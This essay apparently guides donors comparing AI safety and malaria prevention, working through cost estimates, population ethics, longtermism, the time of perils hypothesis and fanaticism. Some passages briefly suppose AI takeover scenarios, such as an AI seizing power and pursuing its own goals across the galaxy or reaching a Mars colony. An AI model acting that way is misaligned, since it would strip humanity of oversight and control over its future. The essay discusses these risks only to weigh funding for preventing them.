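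All of this assumes that people would live ordinary lifespans if AI went well. Nick Bostrom questions that in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without a great medical advance. If AI could bring that advance, people would lose far more than 40 years each to extinction. That strengthens the case for research that makes AI safer, but the prospect of a cure also weakens the case for slowing AI down. About 60 million people die each year. If a one-year delay meant that all of them missed a cure, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points to save as many people as would die because of it.

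### The corrections together

The corrections compound, so the table starts from Lifland's $375 and applies them one after another. It uses the illustrative chances of help and harm given above and the smallest discount in Todd's range.

| Correction | Multiplies the cost by | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland's estimate | | $375 |
| Count only people who would still be alive | 1.6 | $600 |
| Weight deaths by age | 1.5 | $890 |
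| Allow for work that fails or does harm | 5 | $4,500 |
| Allow for diminishing returns | 10 | $45,000 |

AI safety and malaria prevention cost about the same per death prevented until the last row of the table, which makes malaria prevention nine times cheaper. A donor who puts the risk at 25% instead of 10% can divide the final figure for AI safety by 2.5, but malaria prevention is still cheaper. If 80,000 Hours meant that the money would remove a whole percentage point of risk, she can divide the figure by 10 instead, which makes the two costs about equal again.

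Someone who knows of an unusually good AI safety project could reasonably reject the last two corrections, because they describe typical work at the margin. Her cost would then be about $890 per death prevented, and AI safety would easily outrank global poverty. When we count only people now alive, the choice of project matters more than the choice of cause, and the ranking of the two causes remains unsettled.

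### Whether the case for AI needs future people

Scott Alexander argued in 2022 that the case for reducing AI risk doesn't need to rest on future people. Whether or not they matter, he wrote, talking about them is an inefficient way to make people worry about something that may soon kill them and everyone they know. He accepted that valuing future people could change where someone gives in theory. A 1 in a million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 present lives, which GiveWell's charities could save for $30 million. If spending $30 million on AI safety bought only that chance, someone who ignored future people would be indifferent between the two, while someone who counted them would choose AI safety. But he thought that $30 million could probably reduce the risk by much more, and that nobody can reliably calculate such small probabilities anyway.

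Lifland replied that the first claim wasn't obvious. Paying $30 million for a 1 in a million reduction is the same rate as paying $3 billion for 0.01 percentage points. The proposed existential risk fund was prepared to pay up to $1 billion for that, a third as much, and estimates this rough can easily be wrong by a factor of three. He also thought small numbers were unavoidable, because one day of work by an average AI safety researcher must change the risk by some tiny amount, and people still have to decide how to spend their days.

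Lifland's own estimate supports Alexander's argument more than this reply suggests. Lifland estimates that $3 billion would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. At that rate, $30 million would reduce it by 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the reduction Alexander's threshold requires. But Lifland was right that a tenfold margin isn't safe, since diminishing returns alone could eliminate it.

Alexander answered that few real decisions depend on the comparison. He wrote that animal welfare was the only present-day cause that came close to existential risk in Lifland's table. An ordinary person choosing between saving everyone she loves and giving chickens bigger cages, he argued, won't decide by counting QALYs. His own concern for the future was that extinction would be "extra bad", even compared with many billions of deaths. Lifland thought it somewhat dishonest for someone who works on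 AI in large part for that reason to recruit others by mentioning only the deaths of people now alive.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley similarly argue that standard cost-benefit analysis, which puts a money value on citizens' lives, already justifies governments spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Todd illustrated this kind of argument for the United States in his newsletter. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would prevent 3.3 million expected American deaths, which would be worth $16.5 trillion at $5 million per life.

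The US government's standard is much easier to meet than GiveWell's. A $3 billion programme breaks even for the government if it prevents 600 expected American deaths, which requires reducing the risk by about 0.0002 percentage points. To match GiveWell's charities at $5,000 per life, the same programme must reduce the risk by 0.0075 percentage points, about 40 times as much. If a programme falls between the two, it is a good use of American taxes, but a donor would do more good by funding malaria prevention. Lifland objected to using the government's standard for this reason. An effective altruist is supposed to compare a grant with the best alternative anywhere in the world, and that alternative saves lives very cheaply.

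## Decide how much people who do not yet exist count

If a donor counts only people now alive, modest corrections to the estimates can change whether AI safety or malaria prevention ranks higher. The ranking is much less sensitive to such corrections if the donor also counts people who will exist only if humanity survives. Whether to count them is a question in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different people or different numbers of people.

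### Why death has no special status for a total utilitarian

Total utilitarians add up wellbeing, so they think a death is bad because of the good years that nobody gets to live. In the earlier example of three programmes, a child saved from malaria gains 60 good years, and a baby who would not otherwise have existed gets 70. Total utilitarians see no reason to prefer the child's 60 years just because the child already exists.

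Deaths also cause pain and grief, and they waste what parents and teachers have put into a child. He counts these effects, but without them he is indifferent between letting a woman live to 100 and painlessly replacing her at 50 with someone new who lives 50 equally happy years. Most people think the new person's life doesn't make up for what the woman loses.

Common opinion departs from this sum even when only people who already exist are counted. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2015), in *‘Overlapping consensus’ on deaths early in life*, contrasts deprivationism, the view that a death is bad to the extent that it deprives someone of good life, with the intuition that the worst deaths come between about 15 and 30. A total utilitarian accepts deprivationism and applies it to lives that never begin. If many more people would have followed us, a total utilitarian thinks the 8 billion deaths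 are only a small part of the loss from extinction.

### Bostrom's argument

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many people that might be. He puts the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, at about 10^13. A computer built around one star could perform about 10^42 operations a second, and running a human mind takes about 10^17. Computers around all the stars could therefore run about 10^38 minds at a time. If each mind lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means about 10^38 fewer people ever live.

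Bostrom converts this to about 10^29 lives a second, although dividing by the roughly 3 billion seconds in a century gives nearer 3 × 10^28. For readers who doubt that a computer could host a person, he instead assumes 10 billion biological humans around each star and gets more than 10^13 lives a second. The figure of 10^52 people that attendees mentioned at the 2015 conference isn't in this paper.

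Bostrom also has to assume that future lives would be worth living, that each would add its full value however many other happy people there are, and that a life counts the same whenever someone lives it. He concludes that utilitarians should make technology safe, because we could delay space settlement by years or decades at most, while galaxies last for billions of years. He reaches this conclusion even though the premises seem to imply that utilitarians should hurry technology along. If the future would last a billion years, raising the chance of having it by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years.

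Bostrom's argument establishes that safety matters more than speed for a total utilitarian. It doesn't show how either compares with malaria prevention, because he gives no estimate of how much safety a donation buys.

### Greaves and MacAskill's argument

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, do make that comparison. They define the far future as everything after about 100 years. Their claim is that in our most important decisions, such as where to give money, any option that does nearly the most good overall is also nearly the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the next century. The main argument has five premises:

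1. Value is total wellbeing, it counts equally at any date, and uncertain benefits count in proportion to their probability.
2. The best proven way to help people this century saves a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives.
3. The expected number of future people is enormous.
4. Some effects last. Once humanity is extinct it almost certainly stays extinct, and if it survives the present dangers it may last a very long time.
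5. Money can change which of these happens.

For the third premise, they think any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24 future people, but they also try 10^18 and 10^14. The lowest figure assumes that 10 billion people live per century for a million years, about the lifespan of a mammalian species, and that nobody leaves Earth. Thornley, in *Summary*, also gets 10^14, by assuming a 0.1% chance that 10 billion people per century live on Earth until it becomes uninhabitable in a billion years.

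The table gives their estimates of the lives that $100 saves or adds.

| Use of $100 | 10^14 future people | 10^18 | 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets, counting this century only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Detecting asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preventing pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

With 10^14 future people, bed nets beat work on asteroids and narrowly beat work on pandemics, so the argument depends entirely on AI, where the evidence is weakest. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard data exist on what AI safety spending achieves. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would avert 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Under these assumptions, $1 million lowers the risk by 1 in 100 million.

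Lifland's estimate was about 1 in 3 million. The earlier corrections for diminishing returns and for work that fails or does harm lower it to 1 in 150 million, which is surprisingly close to Greaves and MacAskill's estimate. The agreement is partly luck, because they assume a risk 100 times lower than his and think the first improvements are cheaper.

Greaves and MacAskill admit that the claim that wellbeing counts equally at any date is nearly indispensable to their argument. In an earlier draft, they considered a donor who discounts wellbeing by 1% a year simply because it comes later. If population and happiness stay constant forever, she gives all wellbeing after the first 100 years only about 58% as much weight in total as the wellbeing during those years. Almost all moral philosophers reject such discounting, because a pain in the year 3000 is no milder than the same pain today. Economists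 are more divided.

Greaves and MacAskill also argue that people who aren't consequentialists should usually act on the result. They say a person ought to choose one of the best options when an enormous amount is at stake, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and no serious side-constraint applies. A donor who has already set aside $1 million for doing good will find it hard to reject this argument. If she wants to reject the conclusion, she has better grounds for questioning the value of future lives than for questioning this argument.

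### How future people change the worked example

The lowest of the three populations, 10^14, amounts to 12,500 future people for each of the 8 billion now alive. If a future life counts as much as a saved one, the same cut in risk is worth about 12,500 times as much to a total utilitarian as to someone who counts only the living. The illustrative AI grant prevents 8 expected deaths among people now alive, compared with 200 for the malaria grant, but it also preserves 100,000 expected future lives.

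| People counted | Lives preserved by a cut of 1 in a billion | Cut at which AI safety ties with malaria prevention |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion now alive | 8 | 1 in 40 million |
| 10^14 | 100,000 | 1 in 500 billion |
| 10^18 | 1 billion | 1 in 5 × 10^15 |
| 10^24 | 10^15 | 1 in 5 × 10^21 |

The corrections that made AI safety look expensive now matter much less. They raised the cost of preventing a death from $375 to $45,000, but two of them, which account for people who would have died anyway and for the victims' ages, apply only to people alive today. Without those two, the cost is $18,750, which divided by 12,500 is $1.50 per life. Even if AI safety work were a thousand times less effective, it would cost $1,500 per life, less than the $5,000 for malaria prevention.

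The same multiplication applies to harm. A grant that accidentally raises the risk by 1 in a billion reduces the expected number of future lives by 100,000. A donor who accepts the 12,500 figure has to worry more about whether her grant helps or harms, and can mostly stop worrying about how large its effect is.

### What the multiplication takes for granted

The 12,500 figure assumes that future lives will be about as good as the lives we can save now. Bostrom considers it a modest assumption that they will be worth living, because most people think present lives are, and a civilisation able to settle space could probably make life at least tolerable. That is reasonable but not certain. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the average future life is as good as a present one, and a 40% chance that it is as bad as a present life is good. The expected value of a future life is then a fifth of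 the value of a present one, and the multiplier falls to 2,500. If the bad outcome is more likely than the good one, the multiplier turns negative, and a total utilitarian should want extinction to come sooner.

It also assumes that nobody would take our place. Greaves and MacAskill are surely right that humanity wouldn't evolve a second time, but another intelligent species might. Bostrom notes that the larger the region of space we consider, the less sure we can be that aliens won't settle it first. Their happiness would count too, so a total utilitarian shouldn't consider a galaxy lost if others would have filled it. This makes little difference to the 10^14 figure, which includes only people on Earth.

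If AI killed us, the AI itself might survive. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants of comparable moral status, even non-biological ones, and they think an AI that took over might go on to settle the stars. If AI systems can be happy, a future full of them could contain as much wellbeing as the one we lost. The 12,500 figure is based on the assumption that these successors would have no comparable wellbeing. A 30% chance that they would fully replace what we lost lowers the multiplier to 8,750, which hardly affects the ranking, though near-certainty would remove the multiplier. Bostrom's 10^38 lives are minds running on computers, so nobody can consistently use them to show how bad extinction is while assuming that the minds of AI systems count for nothing.

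### The long-run effects of saving a child

So far the comparison has counted the AI grant's effects on the distant future but not the malaria grant's. Greaves and MacAskill deliberately leave out the long-run effects of bed nets because they think the best way to help people this century is unlikely to also be the best way to help everyone after it. But a total utilitarian has to count those effects even if they don't make bed nets the best option, because a saved child may have children and grandchildren.

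In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, the economists Alexandrie and Eden (2023) accept total utilitarianism for the sake of argument and ask what standard models of population imply. In one model, social norms determine how many children people have, so a change in population never fades. If a disaster halves the population, every later generation is half the size it would have been. By the same reasoning, saving 200 children in a population of 8 billion makes every later generation larger by 1 part in 40 million. Over a future of 10^14 people, that adds up to 2.5 million lives, or 12,500 for each child saved. The same multiplier applies to each person saved from extinction, so it cancels out of the comparison, and the AI grant again has to lower the risk by 1 in 40 million to tie.

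In the Barro-Becker model, parents decide how many children to have based on their income and the wages they would give up. Adding people without adding capital changes wages, so the effect on later generations may shrink or grow. Alexandrie and Eden therefore imagine saving a life with bed nets for $5,000 and also giving the region $40,000 of capital, roughly what the world has per person. Wages and family sizes then stay the same, and the larger population persists. At $45,000 per life, $1 million saves 22 people, which leads to about 280,000 lives over the long run. That is nearly three times what the illustrative AI grant achieves, but less than a third of the 1 million lives implied by Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety.

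Alexandrie and Eden report that, assuming 10^24 future people, their package does about 1,000 times as much good as the pandemic work in the table above. They don't compare it with the estimate for AI, which is almost four times higher than theirs. They also warn against taking their own estimate literally, because it holds only if parents keep making decisions in the same way indefinitely, even if cloning or copying minds becomes possible.

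In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. Saving a child now means that somewhat fewer people are born later, until numbers return to what the land can support, so it adds nobody in the long run. In this model, extinction is different from every smaller disaster, since a population can't recover from zero. Alexandrie and Eden point out that economists don't think the model explains modern birth rates, which have fallen as people have become richer.

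But Greaves and MacAskill's figures fit the Malthusian model best. They come from multiplying estimated carrying capacity, the number of people that the available resources can support, by how long civilisation might last. A donor who uses the 10^14 figure has assumed that the population will reach capacity, so she can't consistently add that one child's descendants will enlarge it for a million years. If she expects birth rates to keep the population far below capacity, she can credit bed nets with more long-run benefit, but she should also lower the 10^14.

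Richer and healthier societies may also handle dangerous technology better, or develop it faster. Either effect could matter even if it were far too small to measure. A total utilitarian would value the malaria grant twice as much if it lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 500 billion, and not at all if it raised the risk by that much.

### Other views about future people

In *Population axiology*, Greaves (2017) surveys the main alternatives to the total view and finds serious objections to each. Philosophers have proved that no theory can meet all of several conditions that each look obviously right, so any view about future people requires rejecting something that seems true.

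The table applies five views to the same two grants. It assumes 10^14 future people who each have 70 good years, and an AI grant that lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in a billion. It leaves out the long-run effects of saving children.

| View | When a new happy life makes the world better | Result for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Always | AI ahead by 500 to 1 |
| Critical-level, with the level at 35 good years | When the life has more than 35 good years | AI ahead by 250 to 1 |
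| Average | When it raises the average | AI ahead by about 3 to 1 |
| Person-affecting | Never | Malaria ahead by 25 to 1 |
| Suffering-focused, strict version | Never | Malaria ahead, if it relieves more suffering than it allows |

The best-known objection to the **total view** is what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. A world of 10 billion people with wonderful lives, each worth 100 units of wellbeing, has a total of 1 trillion units. A world of 2 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 unit each, has a total of 2 trillion, so it is better on this view. Some total utilitarians accept this, and say that we can't imagine numbers so large and that even a life worth 1 unit is good for the person living it. The objection bears directly on AI risk because 10^14 future people also outweigh everyone now alive by being so numerous.

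**Critical-level views** avoid the original version of this conclusion by subtracting a fixed amount for each new person. If that amount is 35 good years, a new life of 70 adds only 35. Saving someone who already exists still counts in full, so the case for AI safety is half as strong, and it disappears if future lives average 35 good years or less. These views also imply that adding people with decent lives can be worse than adding someone in torment. Ten people with 20 good years each count as 10 × (20 − 35) = −150, while one person with a life of −50 counts as −50 − 35 = −85.

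On the **average view**, the number of people doesn't matter in itself. The figure in the table assumes that the roughly 100 billion people who have lived so far averaged 30 good years, and that there is a 10% chance of extinction this century. If humanity survives, its 10^14 later members will raise the average to about 70. The AI grant increases the chance of survival by 1 in a billion, which raises the expected average by 40 billionths of a year. The malaria grant adds 12,000 good years. If humanity goes extinct this century, these raise the average across 100 billion people by 120 billionths of a year, but the 10% chance of extinction reduces the expected gain to 12 billionths. If humanity survives, their effect on the average across 10^14 people is negligible. AI safety therefore comes out narrowly ahead, but it would lose if future lives were no better than past ones. A well-known objection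 to the average view is that it implies that a world where everyone is in agony would be improved by adding more people in slightly milder agony.

A donor who holds a **person-affecting view** returns to the estimate for people now alive. Bostrom wrote that for such a donor, extinction is in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease, so the best choice depends on detailed calculations of where she can help most, like those in the last section.

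Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to give less than a 1% chance that some people now alive will see the end of ageing. If that meant a million extra good years each, the 1% chance would be worth 10,000 years per person, or 250 times the 40 years they can otherwise expect. A person-affecting donor might therefore still put AI safety first.

The main difficulty is the non-identity problem. Suppose a government uses up a resource that it could have conserved. The policy changes where people live and whom they meet, so within a century or two it has changed who is born. The people alive then are poorer than the people who would otherwise have lived, but the policy didn't make them worse off, because without it they wouldn't have existed. If an outcome can be worse only by being worse for someone, the government did nothing wrong to them. Greaves and MacAskill make the same point about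 climate change. Nearly all the expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change who those people are.

Many people think that creating a happy person does some good, but much less than saving someone who already exists. This intermediate position is closer to the total view than it sounds. In our example, the two grants tie when a new life counts for about 1/500 of a saved one. A donor who counts a new life at 1/100 of a saved one still prefers the AI grant by about 5 to 1. To rank the malaria grant first, she has to think that creating good lives is worth almost nothing, doubt the 10^14 figure, or doubt that the AI grant works.

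On **suffering-focused views**, preventing suffering takes priority over creating happiness, and on the strictest versions only suffering counts. The happy lives that would follow are then no reason to prevent extinction, and preventing it may be bad because some future people will suffer. Relieving malaria or extreme poverty looks better, although a strict version gives little direct reason to save a child who would otherwise die painlessly. Some AI work could still come first if it prevented vast future suffering. The standard objection to the strict version is that it implies painlessly destroying the world would be the best thing anyone could do.

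### Whether the conclusion survives the other views

Greaves and MacAskill concede that if preventing extinction were the only way to help the far future, their case might depend on something like the total view. They reply that AI could also affect how well a large future population lives. An AI might take power and pursue its own goals across the galaxy. Or a dictator might use AI police and soldiers to prevent rebellion, then hand control to a system that shares his ideology and never dies. In both cases, enormous numbers of people would exist with or without AI safety and policy work, but that work could make their lives better. Thornley writes that avoiding a large number of bad lives in the far future is important on all plausible moral views.

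The arithmetic supports them if such futures are likely enough. Suppose that only a tenth of the illustrative grant's effect concerns these futures, so that it raises the chance of a good one instead of a bad one by 1 in 10 billion. Suppose also that each of the 10^14 inhabitants is better off in the good one by half the value of a good life. The grant is then worth 5,000 lives, 25 times as much as the malaria grant, without counting any benefit from creating people. People who hold total, average, critical-level or suffering-focused views can all accept that, and so can someone who thinks that human survival is bad on balance.

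Person-affecting views are harder to reconcile with Greaves and MacAskill's conclusion. The good and bad futures would contain different people, so on a narrow version of the view neither future is better for anyone. Greaves and MacAskill reply in a footnote that this makes narrow views implausible, and that "wide" versions, which match up people in the two futures and compare their wellbeing, would support their conclusion. This is the non-identity problem again, and it is a strong objection to narrow views. But Greaves and MacAskill have only rejected those views, and have not shown that their conclusion follows from them.

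The reply is weakest on who would live in these futures. Greaves and MacAskill say that the population might consist almost entirely of AI systems, though a dictator might also want many human followers. A donor who doubts that AI systems can feel anything will see a much smaller population to protect. A donor who thinks they can feel has less reason to accept the full multiplier of 12,500 for preventing extinction, since the AI systems that replaced us might live well. The argument from extinction is strongest if AI successors have no wellbeing, while the argument from a fixed population mostly depends on their having it. A donor who is unsure can give each argument partial weight, but she can't count both at full strength.

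Their cost estimate doesn't separate the two arguments either. The 0.1% risk covers every AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, and they don't estimate how much of it involves a large population living badly. Grants would also differ in how they affect that part of the risk. Research that makes AI systems reliably obey their operators could prevent an AI from taking over, but it would also help a dictator who operated them.

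## Test the long-future estimate and the tolerance for long odds

The total utilitarian in the last section put the illustrative AI grant ahead of the malaria grant by 500 to 1. He assumed that 10^14 people would live if humanity avoided extinction. Reaching that number at 10 billion people a century would take 10,000 centuries, and something other than AI could end humanity in any of them. If humanity survives AI but another danger soon ends it, the grant preserves far fewer lives than he assumed.

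### What surviving one century is worth

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, works out how much this matters without disputing total utilitarianism or expected value. His simplest model, which he takes from Toby Ord, assumes that humanity faces the same chance of extinction, r, in every century, and that each century it survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is then

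v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, the whole future is worth only 4v. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and the risk in each later century stays at r. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, for a total of v/r. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r, or f × v.

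The r cancels out because, when the risk is higher, cutting it by a tenth removes more risk but the survivors can expect a proportionally shorter future. Halving a 20% risk is therefore worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk, and even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one more century.

For the two grants, let v be 10 billion lives and suppose, as before, that the AI grant lowers this century's risk by 1 in a billion. The table varies the risk in each later century.

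| Risk in each later century | Expected centuries if we survive this one, including this one | Lives the AI grant preserves | Cut at which it ties with malaria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 50 | 1 in 250 million |
| 1% | 100 | 1,000 | 1 in 5 billion |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 50 billion |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 500 billion |

With a constant risk of 20%, the malaria grant wins by 4 to 1, even though the donor is a risk-neutral total utilitarian who counts every future person in full. The last row matches the result from the previous section. Anyone who expects 10^14 future people is therefore in effect assuming that later risk averages about 0.01% a century, or that it might be even lower.

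Even if the risk stays constant, malaria spending doesn't clearly save more lives. In the corrected version of Lifland's estimate, $1 million lowers the risk by 1 in 150 million, which would preserve about 330 lives in the first row, compared with 200 for malaria. But the estimate is too rough for that lead to be reliable.

Thorstad looks for ways to raise the value of risk reduction while keeping the risk at 20%. In the simple model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, the same cut is worth 0.5v. If value grows with the square of time, it is worth 4.5v. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century, which no known programme could do, is worth only 0.56v.

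Cubic growth gives 60.5v. Such growth could happen if humanity spread through space in every direction at a steady speed, but the expansion would have to begin soon, before one of those 20% risks ended humanity.

The most plausible way to raise the value is to suppose that risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity gets through the present period. Thorstad, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, calls this the time of perils hypothesis. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, surviving this century is worth v + 999v = 1,000v. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth makes survival two percentage points more likely, so the cut is worth 0.02 × 1,000v = 20v, 200 times as much as before.

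The dangerous period also has to be short. If the 20% risk lasts two centuries, the same cut is worth 16v. If it lasts ten, the cut is worth 2.8v, and if it lasts fifty, the value is back to 0.1v, because humanity would almost certainly die out in one of the later dangerous centuries anyway.

### Whether the danger will pass

People who think the risk is high usually blame new technology. Thorstad points out that technology will keep advancing, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Someone who expects risk to fall needs a further argument, and Thorstad examines three.

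Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad asks how much that could achieve. Suppose nations united and each cared about everyone's safety, not just its own citizens'. A country with 5% of the world's population would then care about twenty times as many people, and might value safety twenty times as much. But risk has to fall from 20% to 0.1%, a factor of 200, and Thorstad sees no sign that wisdom will grow that fast.

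Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model gives a more precise reason. As people become richer, an extra purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a well-run society moves workers and researchers into safety work. Under some conditions, risk then falls towards zero. One participant in the EA Forum discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, thought the model depended mainly on safety research reducing risk exponentially and at a fast enough rate.

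Thorstad doubts that it would. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk comes from consumption, which fits climate change better than AI or engineered pandemics. Safety technology can also be dangerous, because a system that can deflect asteroids away from Earth could also be used to send them towards it. Countries may also spend too little on safety because most of the benefit goes to foreigners and future generations.

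Settling other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid or a supervolcano. But Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 from all causes. An AI able to take over Earth could probably reach a colony on Mars too.

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could itself end the danger. Many people who prioritise AI risk make this argument, saying that an AI that reliably pursued human interests could prevent pandemics, wars and the creation of hostile AI systems. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* breaks this view into 18 premises and concludes that it is reasonable to think they are unlikely to all be true. If each premise independently had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all 18 were true would be about 0.0004%. At 75% each, it would be 0.56%.

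Those figures are too pessimistic for our purpose, and Rethink Priorities warns that such multiplication can mislead. Many of the premises concern whether AI is dangerous now, whether the future would be good, or whether something like total utilitarianism is true, and our donor has dealt with those questions separately. Only five concern whether safe AI would bring lasting safety. It would have to:

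- be capable enough to deal with the other risks;
- stop anyone from later deploying a hostile AI;
- remain aligned with human interests indefinitely;
- stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it;
- leave no unknown danger that could still destroy us.

If each has an independent 50% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is about 3%. Suppose the risk in later centuries is 0.01% per century if all five hold and 20% if they don't. If humanity survives this century, it can then expect about 300 more centuries on average, and the AI grant preserves about 3,000 lives, 15 times as many as the malaria grant. The two grants would preserve the same number of lives if the chance of reaching the lower risk were only 0.15%. Thorstad is right that a total utilitarian who puts AI far ahead needs the time of perils hypothesis. But she doesn't need to think it likely, and his objections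 alone don't justify a probability below 0.15%.

A more direct doubt is whether AI safety work leads to survival. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the main danger of superintelligent AI comes from the power it would give people, including the power to make other dangerous technologies more easily. An AI that perfectly obeyed its users would still pose that danger. He also thinks much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If he is right, some AI safety grants increase this century's risk, and their expected harm is greater the longer a safe future would last.

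Thorstad's argument also doesn't affect the estimate based on present lives. He accepts that the benefits to people alive today may justify the cost of some work on existential risk. A donor who supports AI safety for that reason can ignore the later centuries.

### When tiny probabilities decide

With a longer future, the AI grant needs a smaller probability to match the malaria grant. If safe AI would secure a billion years, or 10 million centuries, the two grants tie when the chance of that future is 1.5 in a million. The donor would then be choosing AI based on a 1.5 in a million chance of a very long future, multiplied by a 1 in a billion chance that her grant saves it.

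Many people think the reasoning goes wrong at this point. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes an extreme case in which a donor can either spend $2,000 on bed nets that will certainly prevent one death or fund research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. A donor who maximises expected value has to fund it even if its chance of working is only 1 in 10^100. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that, for any guaranteed benefit and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better.

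The alternative is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but Wilkinson shows that this means refusing a trade most people would presumably accept. Almost everyone would give up saving one life for certain in exchange for a 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion lives. They would presumably also accept another reduction of one part in a million in the probability of success if the number of lives again became vastly larger. After about 14 million such trades, the chance of saving anybody is below 1 in a million. If every trade was an improvement, the last gamble is better than the certain rescue. A donor who rejects that conclusion must refuse one of the trades, however many more lives it offers and however little it reduces the probability.

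In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021), Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem extends beyond Wilkinson's example. They argue that every theory of uncertain prospects must either give up a sure thing for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain, pass up arbitrarily large gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

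A donor could instead put a ceiling on how much value an outcome can have, so that extra lives count for less as the total approaches it. But then she has to know how close the total already is, so whether a gamble on future lives is worth taking could depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt, whom she can't affect. Wilkinson considers such dependence deeply irrational, and his *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends a version of this argument from recent objections.

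According to a summary of his *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney also thinks ruling out fanatical choices altogether creates too serious a problem, but he describes a middle ground. On this view, called permissivism, a person's preferences can be incomplete, so she may have no settled ranking of the safe option and the long shot. A donor who accepts permissivism could fund malaria prevention without believing everyone who chooses AI safety has made a mistake.

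Supporters of AI safety reply instead that the risk itself is not tiny, even if a single donor has little effect on it. AI researchers' median estimate was 10%. On Lifland's original estimate, $3 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 1,000. If 3,000 donors each gave $1 million, every donor would have a 1 in 3 million chance of preventing the catastrophe. If they all ignored chances below 1 in a million, none would give, and humanity would lose the 1 in 1,000 reduction in risk they could have achieved together. One donor with the full $3 billion could fund the same programme under the same rule, so the decision would depend on how the money was divided.

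This is a good argument against applying a threshold to each donor separately. Poverty work needs the same defence. By GiveWell's figures, one monthly course of malaria medicine has only about a 1 in 1,700 chance of preventing a death, and nobody calls it fanatical to pay for that.

But the two cases differ when we add up the small chances. Someone who pays for 2 million courses can be nearly certain of saving many children, because one child's survival is largely independent of another's. All 3,000 AI grants aim to prevent the same event, human extinction, which can happen only once. Even together, they have a 99.9% chance of making no difference to whether humanity survives. Wilkinson says fanatical choices will eventually succeed if enough people make them, but that requires many separate gambles.

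The reply also doesn't account for how much value is at stake. A donor who relies on a 10% risk of catastrophe and a 3% chance of lasting safety isn't being fanatical in the way the positronium donor is, because neither probability is tiny. She is closer to fanaticism if her case needs a one-in-a-million chance that the future lasts a billion years. She should check whether AI safety still comes first after she removes the least likely and most populous futures.

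### Pettigrew's argument from risk aversion

A donor might refuse to be risk-neutral, as 41% of the movement's survey respondents did, without ignoring any possibility. Some people want to give bad outcomes extra weight. Pettigrew (2022) argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that this can count against preventing extinction, even though it could seem to count in favor.

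He uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which the value of a gamble is the value of its worst outcome plus each successive improvement multiplied by R(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. For a risk-neutral person, R(p) is p. For a moderately risk-averse person, it might be p^1.5, which makes every uncertain improvement count for less.

Pettigrew's example is a birdwatcher choosing between a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species and one where she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and otherwise sees none. The expected number at the second reserve is 50, but a risk-averse birdwatcher who gives the 50% chance a weight of 0.5^1.5, or about 0.35, values it at about 35 and prefers the first. Pettigrew thinks this preference is reasonable, and that someone who accepts total utilitarianism about outcomes can choose between uncertain acts in the same way.

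He then considers four futures. One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy life, and the last column shows the weight the risk-averse rule gives each future.

| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion years, nearly everyone very happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | About 99% | About 98.5% |
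| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 67 |
| A billion years, nearly everyone in misery | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

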